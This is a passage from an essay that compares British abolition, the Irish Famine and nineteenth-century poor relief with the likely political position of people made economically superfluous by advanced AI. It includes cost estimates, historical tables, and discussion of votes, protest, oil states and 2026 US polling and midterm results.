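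Nobody would profit from the health of economically superfluous people, and whoever paid for their support would save money if it were cut. Taxpayers and AI companies could therefore resist that support, much as planters resisted emancipation.

Campaigners might also find neglect harder to attack than slavery. William Fox could tell British families that they shared in a crime by buying West Indian sugar. A family that buys cheap goods from an automated factory has not obviously wronged the people who used to work there. Many people feel a stronger duty to stop taking part in harm than to help strangers, and antislavery campaigners could appeal to the stronger duty. Campaigners for displaced workers could try to do the same by arguing that AI companies caused the displacement and owe something for it.

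### Comparing the two groups

In *What helped the voiceless?*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Baker (2020) looks for conditions that help excluded groups in general. The study covers the end of slavery in several countries, the spread of the vote, climate policy and the control of genetic engineering. In Baker's model, a powerful group decides, mostly according to its own material interests, whether to give a weaker one lasting legal protection or political representation.

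The powerful are more likely to exclude a weaker group when they can profit from exploiting it or when including it would be expensive. In the 1780s, for example, every American state whose population was less than 6 percent Black passed an emancipation law, and no other state did. The powerful are more likely to include a weaker group when it can resist, when it would make a useful ally, or when other societies apply pressure. Rulers in central and eastern Europe freed their serfs largely because they thought serfdom made their countries weak in war. The values of the powerful can favor either exclusion or inclusion.

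The table applies these factors to both groups. The scores are the author's own, not Baker's.

| Factor | Enslaved people in British colonies, about 1833 | Economically superfluous people under advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable exploitation | Hurt them greatly, because owners lived on forced labor | Little danger, unless they hold land or other property worth taking |
| Cost of inclusion | Hurt them somewhat: £20 million to owners, then little public spending | Would hurt them, because the cost returns every year |
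| Resistance | Helped them, through strikes and revolt | Would help little, with no work to withhold and automated police to face |
| Alliances | Helped somewhat, because Britain hoped they would keep growing sugar | Would help while politicians need their votes |
| Outside pressure | Little effect, since Britain was usually the one applying it | Uncertain: other countries might shame a harsh government or undercut a generous one |
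| Values | Helped them greatly, despite racism | Probably helpful at first, because most would be fellow citizens |

Enslaved people faced a powerful interest that profited from their exclusion, but several things worked in their favor. Economically superfluous people would not face such an interest, but they would also lack much of that help, so their protection would depend heavily on their votes and other people's values. Baker is more pessimistic about future generations, who cannot resist anyone or offer anything in return. Many past reforms depended on pressure or usefulness, so they give little reason to expect governments to protect such groups.

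Superfluous people in today's democracies would start from a much better position than future generations or enslaved people. They already have the vote and full legal rights, so they would have to keep their inclusion rather than gain it, as enslaved people had to. In Baker's model, such protections are hard to remove once a group has them.

Baker nevertheless expects mass automation to "severely erode democracies globally" unless something offsets it. Workers would lose economic power, and the few owners of a highly unequal economy would have more to fear from voters who wanted to redistribute wealth. Baker suggests that these owners might still avoid conflict if an automated economy were easy enough to hack or sabotage, or might see sharing as safer if they cared little about becoming even richer.

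The model is a rough guide, because Baker is not a professional historian, as the study acknowledges, and because the factors overlap, which makes it easy to count the same advantage twice. Baker also argues that other motives have each mattered about as much as inclusive values, or more. One reader objected that this conclusion depends on the choice of cases. In the reader's view, campaigns by people seeking their own right to vote were bound to show the importance of pressure from the excluded, and they are a poor guide to campaigns on behalf of others. Baker mostly agreed, but replied that successful campaigns by outsiders are rare, which is itself informative. The objection matters here because British abolition was largely a campaign by outsiders, and values probably mattered more in it than in the spread of the vote.

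### What upkeep would cost

The cost of upkeep can be estimated with a simple formula. This is the author's own calculation:

upkeep share = people × yearly support ÷ yearly output

In late 2025, the United States had about 342 million people and an output of about $31 trillion a year. Giving everyone $20,000 a year would cost about $6.8 trillion, or 22 percent of output. The next table is based on these figures and on the assumption that the population and prices stay the same while output grows.

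| Output compared with late 2025 | Share at $20,000 per person | Share at $40,000 per person |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 22% | 44% |
| 2 times | 11% | 22% |
| 5 times | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| 12.3 times | 1.8% | 3.6% |

The last row matches the 1.8 percent of national income that Kaufmann and Pape estimate abolition cost Britain each year. To reach that share, the economy would have to grow 12.6-fold on the first set of figures and 12.3-fold on the second. That would take about 85 years at 3 percent annual growth, but less than ten years at 30 percent, a rate that some people think advanced AI could allow.

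Even 22 percent would be close to what American governments already spend on pensions, health care and other social programs, which is about a fifth of national output. Upkeep could replace part of that spending. But today's workers pay for much of it through taxes on their wages, and they expect to benefit from it when they are old or ill. Under advanced AI, the money would have to come from the owners of machines, who might never expect to need the support.

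The calculation shows only what a country could afford. A small share makes support easier to fund, but it gives no one a reason to fund it. The amount of support is also a political choice. If people expect their incomes to keep up with the rest of the economy, upkeep will stay at 22 percent however rich the country becomes. If the government is free to set the amount, the share may fall simply because the government lets people get poorer.

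Upkeep could also become more expensive as machines compete with people for land and energy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, David Duvenaud said that the resources needed to keep one "legacy human" alive might instead support millions of virtual beings, which could seem more sympathetic and morally superior. Spending so much on a human might then look irresponsible. If half of each person's $20,000 goes on food, housing and energy, and these become ten times as expensive while other prices stay the same, the same standard of living would cost $110,000. After 12.3-fold growth, upkeep would take about 10 percent of output instead of 1.8 percent.

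Duvenaud also expects upkeep to change politics. People whose whole income came from the government could improve their position only by persuading it to give their group more, so many might become full-time activists. He thinks this would make politics unstable and give governments a reason to take power from citizens. The danger would be smaller if everyone received the same payment under a fixed rule, because groups would have less to fight over.

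### Enslaved people who could not work

Some enslaved people in the British Caribbean were already of little use to their owners before emancipation. Caribbean Family History's *Allocation of Compensation* explains that Parliament based slave owners' compensation on the average price of enslaved people in each colony and on their age and occupation. The valuation form published in The Gazette listed foremen, tradesmen, field laborers and domestic servants, and had a separate line for anyone "aged, diseased, or otherwise non-effective".

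In Jamaica, 15,656 people were classed as non-effective, about 5 percent of those enslaved there. Owners received just under £20 for the average enslaved person but only a few pounds for someone in this class. They were paid even if feeding that person had cost them more than he or she could earn.

Parliament foresaw that owners might abandon people they no longer wanted. The 1833 Act, as published in the Irish Statute Book, allowed an owner to release an apprentice early. If the apprentice was 50 or older, or too ill to earn a living, the owner still had to provide support until the apprenticeship would have ended, in 1840 at the latest. Owners also had to give apprentices whatever medical care colonial law had required under slavery.

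Under the Act, if a child under twelve lacked adequate support, a magistrate had to bind the child as an apprentice, normally to the mother's employer, until the age of 21. A five-year-old could therefore receive sixteen years of support in exchange for work, while an old man whose owner released him could count on six at most. Jamaican mothers rejected this arrangement. According to Griffith-Hughes, they signed only nine of the 39,013 young children freed in 1834 into apprenticeship.

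The rules did little for old and sick people. Under slavery, Jamaican overseers had customarily excused them and mothers of six or more children from field work. During apprenticeship, many overseers stopped doing so. In *The West Indies in 1837*, the campaigners Sturge and Harvey write that people who had been exempt for years had to do "the severest kind of labor". Owners had only a few years left to use these workers, so they had less reason to spare them. Jamaican law did require owners to give infirm and disabled people clothing and the necessities of life, but Sturge and Harvey called such provisions "vague and valueless".

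Sturge and Harvey also met a blind man who seemed to be over eighty, probably in Antigua, where everyone had been free since 1834. He told them the estate allowed him only six pints of cornmeal a week and had given him none the week before. He had come to a mission for help, and some of the money for people like him came from donors in London. Sturge and Harvey were looking for evidence against the planters, so they may have reported the worst cases. Still, he depended on an estate that no longer needed his labor and on donors who could stop giving.

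After full freedom, responsibility for people who could not work passed increasingly to families, charities and local parishes. Johnston (2019), in *Poor Relief and Philanthropy in the British West Indies, 1834–1938*, finds that the colonies had no experience of running poor relief before emancipation. Barbados and Jamaica did not bring it under central laws until the 1880s. Most applicants for relief were women. Johnston concludes that in a hundred years parish relief never addressed the causes of poverty, and that poor people did more for one another than the parishes did by sharing food, pooling savings and forming friendly societies, whose members paid in and could draw help when in need.

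In 1937–38 Barbados became the first British colony to give poor old people a pension that did not depend on earlier contributions. By then, almost everyone who had been enslaved there was dead. Britain had introduced such pensions only in 1908, so part of the delay reflects how little governments then did for the old. But the British state promised slave owners £20 million within months of proposing emancipation and made no comparable provision for the people those owners had worn out.

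Friendly societies could help members who were too ill to work because other members were still earning. If advanced AI displaced nearly everyone in a community at once, they would have little to pool.

### Parliament and the unemployed in Britain

The Parliament that freed the enslaved also reduced support for unemployed people in Britain. Two weeks after slavery became illegal in August 1834, the Poor Law Amendment Act became law for England and Wales. Since 1601, poor people had been able to ask their home parish for help. Johnston describes how the new law restricted relief outside workhouses, tested people's means and expanded the workhouses, on the theory that harsh conditions would deter anyone who could manage without help.

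The law's supporters had moral arguments too. The clergyman Joseph Townsend had argued in 1786 that relief made poor people lazy. Thomas Malthus, a clergyman and economist, thought it encouraged them to have more children than the economy could employ. Many evangelical Christians accepted these ideas, and evangelicals were also prominent in the antislavery movement. They could consistently accept these ideas and oppose slavery if they believed that everyone should be free to work and should then live on what they earned. That belief gives people a strong reason to oppose slavery but only a weak one to support adults whose work nobody wants.

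### The Irish poor in the Famine

Ireland had been part of the United Kingdom since 1801. In 1836 a royal commission estimated that 585,000 Irish laborers, with 1.8 million dependents, were out of work for thirty weeks of the year. Many British politicians thought Ireland was overpopulated. About three million of its roughly eight million people lived mainly on potatoes. A plant disease began to destroy the crop in 1845 and ruined almost the entire harvest of 1846.

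The government at first made most people work for relief, even though it had little useful work for them. By March 1847 more than 700,000 people were building roads and doing other public works, often when already weak from hunger. The government then replaced the works with soup kitchens, which fed about three million people a day at their peak that July. The soup kitchens cost less than the public works and saved many lives. They showed that the British state could feed a large population that produced almost nothing in return.

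The government closed the kitchens that autumn, long before the Famine ended, and left relief to the Irish Poor Law, funded by local property taxes. About a million people, roughly one in eight, died between 1845 and 1852, and more than a million emigrated.

Britain financed this relief in a way that gave landlords a reason to get rid of poor tenants. A landlord had to pay the whole tax on any holding valued at £4 a year or less, and many tenants of these holdings could no longer pay rent. Each family that left reduced the landlord's taxes and freed land for grazing. Parliament made eviction easier in 1847 by denying public relief to anyone who occupied more than a quarter of an acre, so starving families had to give up their land to qualify. Police recorded almost 250,000 people as permanently evicted between 1849 and 1854. The historian James Donnelly thinks the full number from 1846 to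 1854, including people landlords pressed into leaving, was almost certainly more than half a million.

An AI company that had to support the people living near its data centers would have a similar reason to want them gone. The 1833 Act addressed this problem for a short time by keeping owners responsible for old people they released. A national tax would work better because no company could lower its own bill by driving people away.

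Historians estimate that the Treasury spent £8 million to £10 million on the Famine, much of it as loans. Parliament cancelled the remaining debt in 1853 but extended the income tax to Ireland at the same time. The Treasury's Famine spending was at most half of the £20 million that Parliament had granted to slave owners. Britain paid owners about £25 for each of the more than 800,000 people it emancipated, and spent about £1 on Famine relief for each person in Ireland.

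This comparison is evidence that Parliament paid property owners much more readily than people in need. It does not show that Britain cared more about enslaved people than about the Irish, though it is often used that way. None of the £20 million went to the enslaved, and Britain spent far more on upkeep for the Irish poor than for the freed people of the Caribbean.

### What Irish seats in Parliament achieved

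Unlike the enslaved, the Irish had representatives in the House of Commons. They held 105 seats, nearly a sixth of the total, though Ireland had almost a third of the United Kingdom's population. In February 1847 the Irish leader Daniel O'Connell told the House that a quarter of his country's people would die unless Parliament saved them. The same month, the Conservative Lord George Bentinck proposed lending £16 million to build Irish railways, which would have created paid work. The prime minister, Lord John Russell, opposed the plan and threatened to resign over it. The Commons rejected it by 332 votes to 118.

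Irish members could not win such votes alone, and many did not represent the people who were starving. By 1850 only about 45,000 people in Ireland could vote, out of more than six million. Many members were landlords or depended on landlords' support. An Irish member, William Gregory, proposed the quarter-acre rule, and fewer than ten members voted against it. In 1849 the government made the rest of Ireland pay an extra tax to support the poorest districts, instead of spreading the cost across the United Kingdom. The head of the Irish Poor Law, Edward Twisleton, resigned in protest, arguing that Britain could prevent the deaths for a fairly small sum.

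If economically superfluous people kept the vote, they could be a majority of the electorate, which would give them a great advantage over the Irish poor. The Irish case more closely resembles that of a country whose displaced people live mostly in a few regions, or of people in poor countries who depend on taxes raised elsewhere. People in either position might take part in decisions about their upkeep and still lose every important vote.

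### Sympathy for the Irish

Some people who had fought slavery also tried to help Ireland. William Forster, a Quaker minister and brother-in-law of the abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton, toured the worst districts in the winter of 1846–47 to organise relief. Quakers ran some of the first soup kitchens. But in 1849, when the government hoped they would resume their work, they replied that the need was too great for private charity and that only the state could raise enough money.

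Other people with antislavery connections favored strict limits on relief. Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official who supervised it, had married a daughter of the abolitionist Zachary Macaulay. Lord Howick, who had argued in 1833 for complete freedom in the Caribbean, sat in Russell's cabinet as Earl Grey. In *Famine, Land and Politics* (1999), the historian Peter Gray counts both men among a group who wanted to use the crisis to make Irish society more self-reliant. Howick had expected freed Jamaicans to feed themselves, but many of the Irish could not.

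Public sympathy also faded quickly. In early 1847 Queen Victoria issued a letter asking churches to collect money for Ireland, and they raised about £170,000. A second letter that October raised only about £30,000, although many people were still dying. The economy had worsened, Irish refugees were crowding into British cities, and many Britons thought they had already done enough. The antislavery public, by contrast, had kept up its campaign for years at a time. It could look forward to a final victory, whereas donors to Ireland saw the same need return after they had given.

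### Disputes over the comparison

Historians disagree about why Britain did not do more for Ireland. Gray emphasizes ideology, including a belief that God had sent the blight to correct a corrupt society. The economic historian Joel Mokyr points out that Britain soon afterwards spent over £69 million on the Crimean War, which suggests it could have afforded much more relief. Mary Daly, in *The Famine in Ireland* (1986), warns against judging the government by later standards of what a state can and should do. Infectious diseases that doctors of the time could not cure caused many of the deaths, so extra money would not have saved everyone.

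Charles Read, in *The Great Famine in Ireland and Britain's Financial Crisis* (2022), gives more weight to finance. Britain had a severe banking crisis in 1847, partly because it was sending gold abroad to pay for imported food. Read argues that the crisis limited how much ministers could borrow and pushed them to shift the cost onto Ireland. Parliament faced no such emergency when it borrowed to pay the slave owners in 1835. On this view, the contrast between £20 million and less than £10 million reflects the state of the money markets as well as the government's priorities.

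The Irish poor also had more leverage than the comparison suggests. Irishmen made up more than a third of the British army in 1840, British farmers hired Irish workers at harvest, and landlords wanted rent from any tenant who could pay it. The Irish poor are therefore an imperfect model for people whom nobody needs. But if their usefulness did not secure them enough relief, people who are less useful have more reason to worry.

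Read's explanation is more favorable to the ministers than Gray's, but it gives little reassurance to people who would depend on government support, because even a government that sincerely wanted to support them could cut their payments in a financial crisis. Parliament could delay an antislavery measure for a year and still pass it, but a family without food cannot wait for the markets to recover.

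## What power a sympathetic public would keep once AI does the work

The British antislavery public could help enslaved people because it was not enslaved itself. Its members had shops, trades and chapels, and after 1832 many of them could vote. They would have kept all of this if the campaign had failed. Economically superfluous people may have few such allies, because advanced AI would displace nearly everyone who works for a living, and most potential protectors would need protection themselves.

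As AI takes over more work, the sympathetic public overlaps more with the people it would protect. If AI has displaced one worker in ten, there are nine people with jobs to vote, strike and pay taxes on behalf of each person without one. If it has displaced nine in ten, each remaining worker would have to protect nine others, but workers' taxes could not cover those people's upkeep and their strikes would disrupt very little.

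The overlap also has an advantage. British campaigners spent decades persuading people to care about strangers across an ocean, but displaced people would already care about their own incomes. Workers who expected to lose their jobs next would also have a selfish reason to help, though many may not expect it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62 percent of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on the workforce over the next twenty years, but only 28 percent thought it would affect their own jobs.

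### Votes

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, responds to fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that automation does not take away anyone's right to vote. On this view, people will still elect representatives and regulate AI, and governments could direct support to those who lose their jobs.

Retired people are good evidence for this view. Nearly a fifth of Americans are 65 or older, most of them do no paid work, and politicians of both parties are afraid to cut their pensions. But most other voters still work, many of them have retired parents, and nearly all of them expect to grow old. No country has held an election in which hardly any voters did work that anyone needed.

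Votes also have power only if the losers of an election accept the result. Carvalho follows a theory by economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that European elites shared power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots, strikes and revolution. The British Reform Act of 1832 fits this theory well. If the theory is right, elites who no longer fear unrest lose their original reason for sharing power. They may still share it for other reasons, since laws and habits can last after the original reason is gone.

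Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but have less and less influence on what governments do. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until voters could no longer follow or criticise their government's actions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, David Duvenaud predicted that candidates would promise to keep people in charge and then find no workable way to slow automation. He compared this to nuclear weapons, which he said nobody had ever put to a referendum. Swiss voters rejected a ban on them in 1962, but none of the countries that built them asked its voters first.

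Living on public payments could also divide the majority if, as Duvenaud expects, groups compete for larger payments. He thinks each group would argue that its way of life deserves support more than its neighbors' does. British antislavery voters were not competing with enslaved people for the same payments.

### Taxes and purchases

Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. Advanced AI would remove most of that revenue and leave governments dependent on AI companies. Dorrell warns that such governments might respond to a narrower set of corporate interests, and Carvalho expects the companies to gain a large say in what governments pay for.

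Displaced people would still pay some taxes, such as sales taxes on what they bought with government payments. These taxes would give them no leverage, because the government would only be taking back money it had given them. If they refused to pay, it could reduce the payments by the same amount.

Boycotts would have a similar weakness. A single company would still lose money if customers on public support went to a competitor. In 2025, for example, OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, a model many users were fond of, and gave way when they protested. But companies as a group would fund most of these customers' spending through taxes, so they would lose little or nothing if the public support and the purchases both stopped. The British sugar boycott did only modest economic damage even though its supporters were spending money they had earned.

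Carvalho describes an extreme case in which the rich stop needing customers. A family that owns a car factory could convert it to make robots, which would build the family's houses, grow its food and make its clothes. Nobody could boycott the family, and the state would have no sales or wages to tax. Few families could go that far, because robots need chips, metals and energy from elsewhere, but even partial self-sufficiency would weaken both consumers and tax collectors.

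### Protest

Duvenaud's example of effective protest is the convoy of Canadian truckers who occupied central Ottawa for several weeks in 2022 to oppose a vaccine requirement at the US border. They had big trucks because they drove them for a living, and he thinks people without such work will be much less able to cause disruption. He also thinks Canada ended its pandemic lockdowns sooner than health officials wanted because the economy needed people to go out to work.

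The Canadian government eventually used emergency powers to clear the convoy, and banks froze some protesters' accounts under those powers. A federal court ruled in 2024 that the government had acted unreasonably, so the law did protect the protesters, but long after the protest had ended. People who lived entirely on public payments would have more to fear from a freeze.

AI can also help governments stop protests early. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial recognition systems, and that these purchases helped suppress it. China also exports the technology, particularly to autocracies and weak democracies.

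Residents would keep one kind of leverage that doesn't depend on their work, because AI companies need land, electricity and water, and many communities can refuse permission to build. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026. Companies can build elsewhere, and national governments can overrule local ones, so communities are more likely to win money or guarantees this way than to stop AI.

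### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 East Germans marched against their government, the security forces held their fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government also has to avoid doing too much harm to the population its soldiers and police come from.

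This restraint is weaker when the security forces have no ties to the protesters, as would be the case with robots. Bahrain's monarchy, for example, has long recruited many of its police from abroad, and it crushed the 2011 uprising with support from Saudi troops and Emirati police.

Duvenaud said that soldiers also make coups difficult, because a plotter has to convince so many of them. When someone claims on the radio to be the new president, people can call soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. If a few people held administrator access to a robot army, nobody could check this way, and the plotter would have hardly anyone to convince.

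Civil servants might lose their discretion too. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect governments to give most administrative decisions to AI once it makes them better and more cheaply. Cheap monitoring could then allow almost perfect enforcement of laws that were written expecting officials to overlook small breaches. In 2022, for example, American regulators made Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty intersections, as human drivers often do.

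Officials' discretion does not always help the weak. The special magistrates who supervised apprenticeship had wide discretion, and most used it to favor the planters. Bullock and colleagues think capable AI could treat poor taxpayers more fairly than today's crude automated audits do.

Under full automation, only the few people who command or maintain the systems would have the power to refuse. A dozen engineers might be able to stop what once took a regiment to stop, but a government would also have far fewer people to vet, reward or replace.

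### Evidence from oil states

Many states that depend on oil or minerals serve their people badly, as the leverage argument predicts. Workers there also tend to receive a small share of income, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), an economics paper. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can ignore the public because people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and because rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and social elites loyal. But many of these countries had autocratic rulers before anyone found oil, so oil may not have caused all of these problems.

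Norway, the standard exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil. But Norwegians also never became economically superfluous. Most adults work, and most state revenue still comes from sources other than oil, so they have kept their economic leverage as well as their votes.

The citizens of the Gulf monarchies come closer to a population living on AI income. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and foreigners do most of the work. Citizens receive well-paid public jobs, free health care and other benefits, although the economy could run without most of their labor. Foreign workers, whose labor the economy needs, have far fewer rights. In these countries, citizenship protects people better than economic usefulness does, which counts against a simple version of the leverage argument.

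But the citizens have little political power. Duvenaud describes relatives of Saudi princes who hold comfortable make-work posts and can lose them for causing trouble. Kuwaitis had an elected parliament with real powers until May 2024. The emir then dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, though the state kept paying citizens their benefits.

A government can evidently support citizens who have little political power for decades, at least where the citizens are few and oil income is large, as in the Gulf states. But Gulf rulers still rely on their citizens as soldiers and officials, and need them to accept the ruling family, so even these citizens are not superfluous.

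### Who could protect people from outside

A displaced population might still find powerful protectors, most obviously the owners of AI. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Open Thread 415*, a January 2026 post, that very little generosity would be enough. Keeping people as well off as they are today would take 1 percent of all wealth if the economy grew a hundredfold, and 0.0001 percent if it grew a millionfold. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. On Alexander's figures, most owners could even be selfish, because the owners of a tenth of all wealth could supply the 1 percent by giving away a tenth of what they own.

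Some owners have promised more than that. Alexander notes in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. Fortune has since reported, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), that the company's seven founders have each pledged 80 percent of their equity. They can give it away and still jointly control most shareholder votes. Recipients of gifts made on such terms still depend on the donors' goodwill, because the donors keep their power.

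Carvalho doubts that elites would stay generous. A feudal lord dealt every day with his steward, butler and blacksmith, whereas owners of robots could live apart from everyone else and lose any sense of shared identity with them. British abolition counts against part of this argument, because most campaigners had never met an enslaved person. But the campaigners were mainly asking other people to give up property, while AI owners would be giving up their own income. That makes AI owners more like the planters, few of whom freed the people they enslaved before the law required it.

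Officials could also protect people as long as their offices carried real power. Foreign publics might try, as the British public did for people in the Caribbean. But AI would displace workers abroad too, and Carvalho thinks most countries could come to depend on American AI for their economies and defense, leaving them little to threaten the United States with. These countries would be freer to act if AI became cheap enough for each to run its own.

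Duvenaud calls AI systems aligned with ordinary users "the biggest reason for hope". Such systems could warn people that a policy would take away their influence, advise them how to vote and help them organise. He sees two obstacles. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as some did before the First World War. Governments also have good reason to stop AI from helping people build bombs, and they might extend the ban to helping people organise an effective protest. Citizens would then have what he calls "hobbled civilian versions", while the state kept AI that did whatever it asked.

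Beyond giving advice, AI systems could refuse to help a government crush its people. Because they would be doing the work, their refusal would have the force that a general strike has now. Whether they would refuse depends on how their makers train them, which leaves much of the decision with AI owners and governments.

### Whether rivalry leaves room for costly kindness

Even a well-meaning government might cut people's upkeep if its rivals were spending the same money on AI and weapons. Britain was unusually free of this pressure. After Trafalgar in 1805 no other navy could match its own, and it could use its ships to make competitors bear some of the cost of ending the slave trade. Still, it outlawed its own trade during the war against Napoleon rather than waiting until it was safe. Ministers had presented the first bill, in 1806, as a way to weaken an enemy, so rivalry can help a moral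 cause when the same policy serves both.

A simple model shows how far a generous country might fall behind. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and each grows every year by 30 percent of whatever output it does not spend on upkeep. One spends nothing on its people. The other spends 22 percent of its starting output, the share that would give every American $20,000 a year at present. If that sum stays fixed, and starting output is 1, their outputs after *t* years are:

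- without upkeep: 1.3^*t*
- with upkeep: 0.22 + 0.78 × 1.3^*t*

The generous country ends up about 22 percent smaller than its rival, or roughly eleven months behind. If upkeep instead rises with the economy and always takes 22 percent of output, the generous country grows by only 23.4 percent a year. It is 41 percent smaller than its rival after ten years and 65 percent smaller after twenty.

On these assumptions, a state with a rival has room to give its people a fixed standard of living, but much less room to give them a share in growth. Even an eleven-month gap could matter if a short lead in AI were enough to disarm an opponent. But the model exaggerates the gap, because a real rival would also spend something on its people.

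Writers on AI disagree about how fierce the rivalry would be. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to push states into giving AI more and more power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to them, Tom Davidson argues that only a few countries and companies would lead in AI, and that their leaders would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He adds that honest AI advisers could warn these leaders where competition was leading. Duvenaud agrees that coordination could prevent the worst outcomes, but doubts that people will manage it before they lose their influence.

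Davidson's argument gives more reason to expect protection for leaders than for the public. Presidents and chief executives would have strong reason to agree on terms that kept them in power, but those terms need not include anything for people they no longer needed.

### What today's citizens start with

People in today's democracies have votes, property, courts that enforce their rights, and friends and relatives among the powerful. Enslaved people had almost none of these. Anyone who wanted to abandon today's citizens would have to overcome these protections, and a majority would probably resist.

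Owning property could be a large advantage. Davidson argues that if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be human, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves at over 50 percent. Alexander calculates that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million if it grew a hundredfold along with the economy. On this view, even modest savings could replace a wage.

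But many people have no such savings. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that the ability to work is spread across the whole population, while a small group owns most capital and an even smaller one owns AI services. According to Federal Reserve figures, the poorer half of American households hold about 2.5 percent of household wealth. Alexander accepts that people whom AI displaces early could suffer badly before the economy has grown enough to make support cheap.

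People can also lose property or sell it. Duvenaud said that English aristocrats had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new fortunes. Without wages, anyone who lost their capital would find it hard to rebuild. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticises a forecast in which people hold claims to resources in space, but the wealthy end up in control because others can trade their claims away.

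Family ties to powerful people are harder to lose. Some enslaved people were their owners' children. Some fathers freed these children and others kept them enslaved, so kinship did not guarantee freedom. But AI executives and politicians have parents, siblings and old schoolfriends throughout the population, and no law treats those people as property. Such ties could restrain the powerful for a generation or more, though they would weaken if the rich came to live apart from everyone else.

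Davidson adds that a gradual process gives people time to notice what is happening and respond, with help from AI. Carvalho himself describes the collapse of democracy as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Drago and Laine reply in The Intelligence Curse that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, and that people should doubt that any arrangement in which they hold no power will last.

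These advantages make it unlikely that an established democracy would suddenly abandon its people. They protect less against slow losses, which may never give people a clear moment to resist. Davidson also concedes that power and wealth could become highly concentrated. He mainly disputes the idea that everyone, including the rich, would lose control. Most displaced people would not be rich, so they could lose control even if he is right.

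### Opinion and mobilization in late 2026

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent said AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

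Politicians now campaign on holding technology companies to account. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and governors' races with ads on the subject, whereas Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns on this issue, so it has reason to stress its importance. But PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

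The industry's money did not prevent this. AI-focused groups had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, Chow writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). A South Carolina senator who had received $4.5 million in AI money lost to a challenger who attacked her over a data center.

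It is less clear how many seats AI decided. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as strong supporters of AI, but this means little without the same count for the winners. Mills quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. British antislavery voters in 1832 were far more focused on their issue, and many candidates had to promise them emancipation.

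Public support has also not yet produced much federal law. In May 2025, more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy, but the federal government sided with industry against state regulation, according to *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not passed, and Reason criticises it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026). Neither the bill nor the lawsuit would guarantee displaced people an income.

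People are making these demands while employers still need their work. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Strikes can still win limits on automation. Dorrell notes that Hollywood writers won protections against the use of AI in scriptwriting in 2023, and that American dockworkers later won them against fully automated equipment. The people who could act as protectors still have most of their economic leverage, but so far they have used it mainly to defend their own jobs and neighborhoods, and much less to secure an income for everyone AI might displace.

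## Which British protections lasted, and what could be fixed in advance for an AI economy

People could use the leverage they have now to secure guarantees for when they have less. Such guarantees are worth having only if they last after the people who won them lose interest or power. British abolition offers a partial test, because the antislavery public had won several measures by 1838 and then became much less active. Parliament never restored slavery, and it kept naval patrols off West Africa until the 1860s. But in 1846 it began to remove the tariff that protected free-grown sugar from slave-grown sugar, and by 1854 that protection was gone.

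### The end of the sugar preference

Cuban and Brazilian sugar was cheaper than West Indian sugar, but until 1846 Britain taxed it so heavily that merchants who brought it to British ports sold it on to continental Europe. British families bought colonial sugar at higher prices. Britain had created this preference long before emancipation to help its planters. Once those planters had to pay wages, it also protected free workers from competition with slave labor. Absell traces the duties month by month, in shillings per hundredweight (112 pounds):

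| Period | Colonial sugar | Foreign free-grown sugar | Foreign slave-grown sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1840 to November 1844 | 25 | 66 | 66 |
| November 1844 to February 1845 | 25 | 36 | 66 |
| March 1845 to July 1846 | 14 | 23 | 63 |
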